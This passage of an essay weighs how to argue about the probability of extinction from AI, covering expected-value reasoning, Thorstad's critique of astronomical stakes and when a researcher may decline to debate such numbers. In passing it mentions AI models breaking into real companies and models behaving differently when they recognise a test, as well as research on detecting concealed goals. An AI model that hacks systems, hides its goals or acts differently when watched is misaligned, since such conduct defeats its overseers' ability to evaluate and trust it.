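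The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied in the comments that he had used 1 percent only to illustrate how expected value works, and that the carols were far less credible than the dangers under discussion. Another commenter observed that serious people argue for a high present risk, while nobody argues for the carols. The evidence about AI, such as models breaking into real companies, is incomplete, but the mugger has no evidence of that kind.

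A related mistake is to confuse the chance of a disaster with the chance that a particular action will prevent it. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound on what is plausible, that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has one chance in 100,000 of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would have killed everyone alive, the spending saves an expected 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each. Rich countries often pay much more than that to prevent a death. But the one in 100,000 is a guess, and if the true chance is a thousand times smaller, the cost rises to $12.5 million a life.

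Critics have a stronger objection to arguments that rest on astronomical stakes. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) says that people who count all future generations when valuing the prevention of extinction often ignore the risks that would remain. If humanity faced a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, surviving this one would give it only about four more centuries on average. To get trillions of future lives, one must also assume that the risk will soon fall very low and stay there for an extremely long time. This weakens the argument that preventing extinction outweighs every other cause, but not the argument for preventing it for the sake of people alive today.

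### What a researcher may refuse

Together, the revised first premise and the second justify refusing to debate a number. A compiler specialist sent a 40-page essay arguing that p(doom) is 30 percent can reasonably leave it unread. An expert on training methods can reasonably turn down a panel on whether the figure is closer to 5 percent or 50. Neither has to find an error in the argument first, and it would be unfair to accuse them of denying the danger.

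Someone who declines to discuss extinction by AI because nobody has a good method of estimating the risk can consistently say, "I have no idea, and I don't think you have either." But they can't go on to say that the risk is low, or practically zero, because that is also an estimate.

The refusal is also narrower than people sometimes want. It is no reason to reject a talk on a question that experiments can investigate, such as whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Critics of the numbers can still want more research and better methods. *Democratising Risk*, for example, objects to the simplistic models and expected-value calculations in the study of existential risk, but recommends learning from climate science and disaster planning instead of abandoning the subject.

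Refusing to discuss the claim is harder in some jobs. The head of an AI company who decides to train a more capable model is acting as if the risk were acceptable, and so is a regulator who lets the training go ahead. Both are relying on some estimate of the risk, even if they never state a probability because they want to avoid false precision.

The argument does not justify insulting people who make the claim, because it rests on the limits of everyone's knowledge, including the sceptic's. A programme chair who accepts it could reply that the workshop does not take papers estimating the probability of extinction but would gladly consider one on detecting concealed goals.
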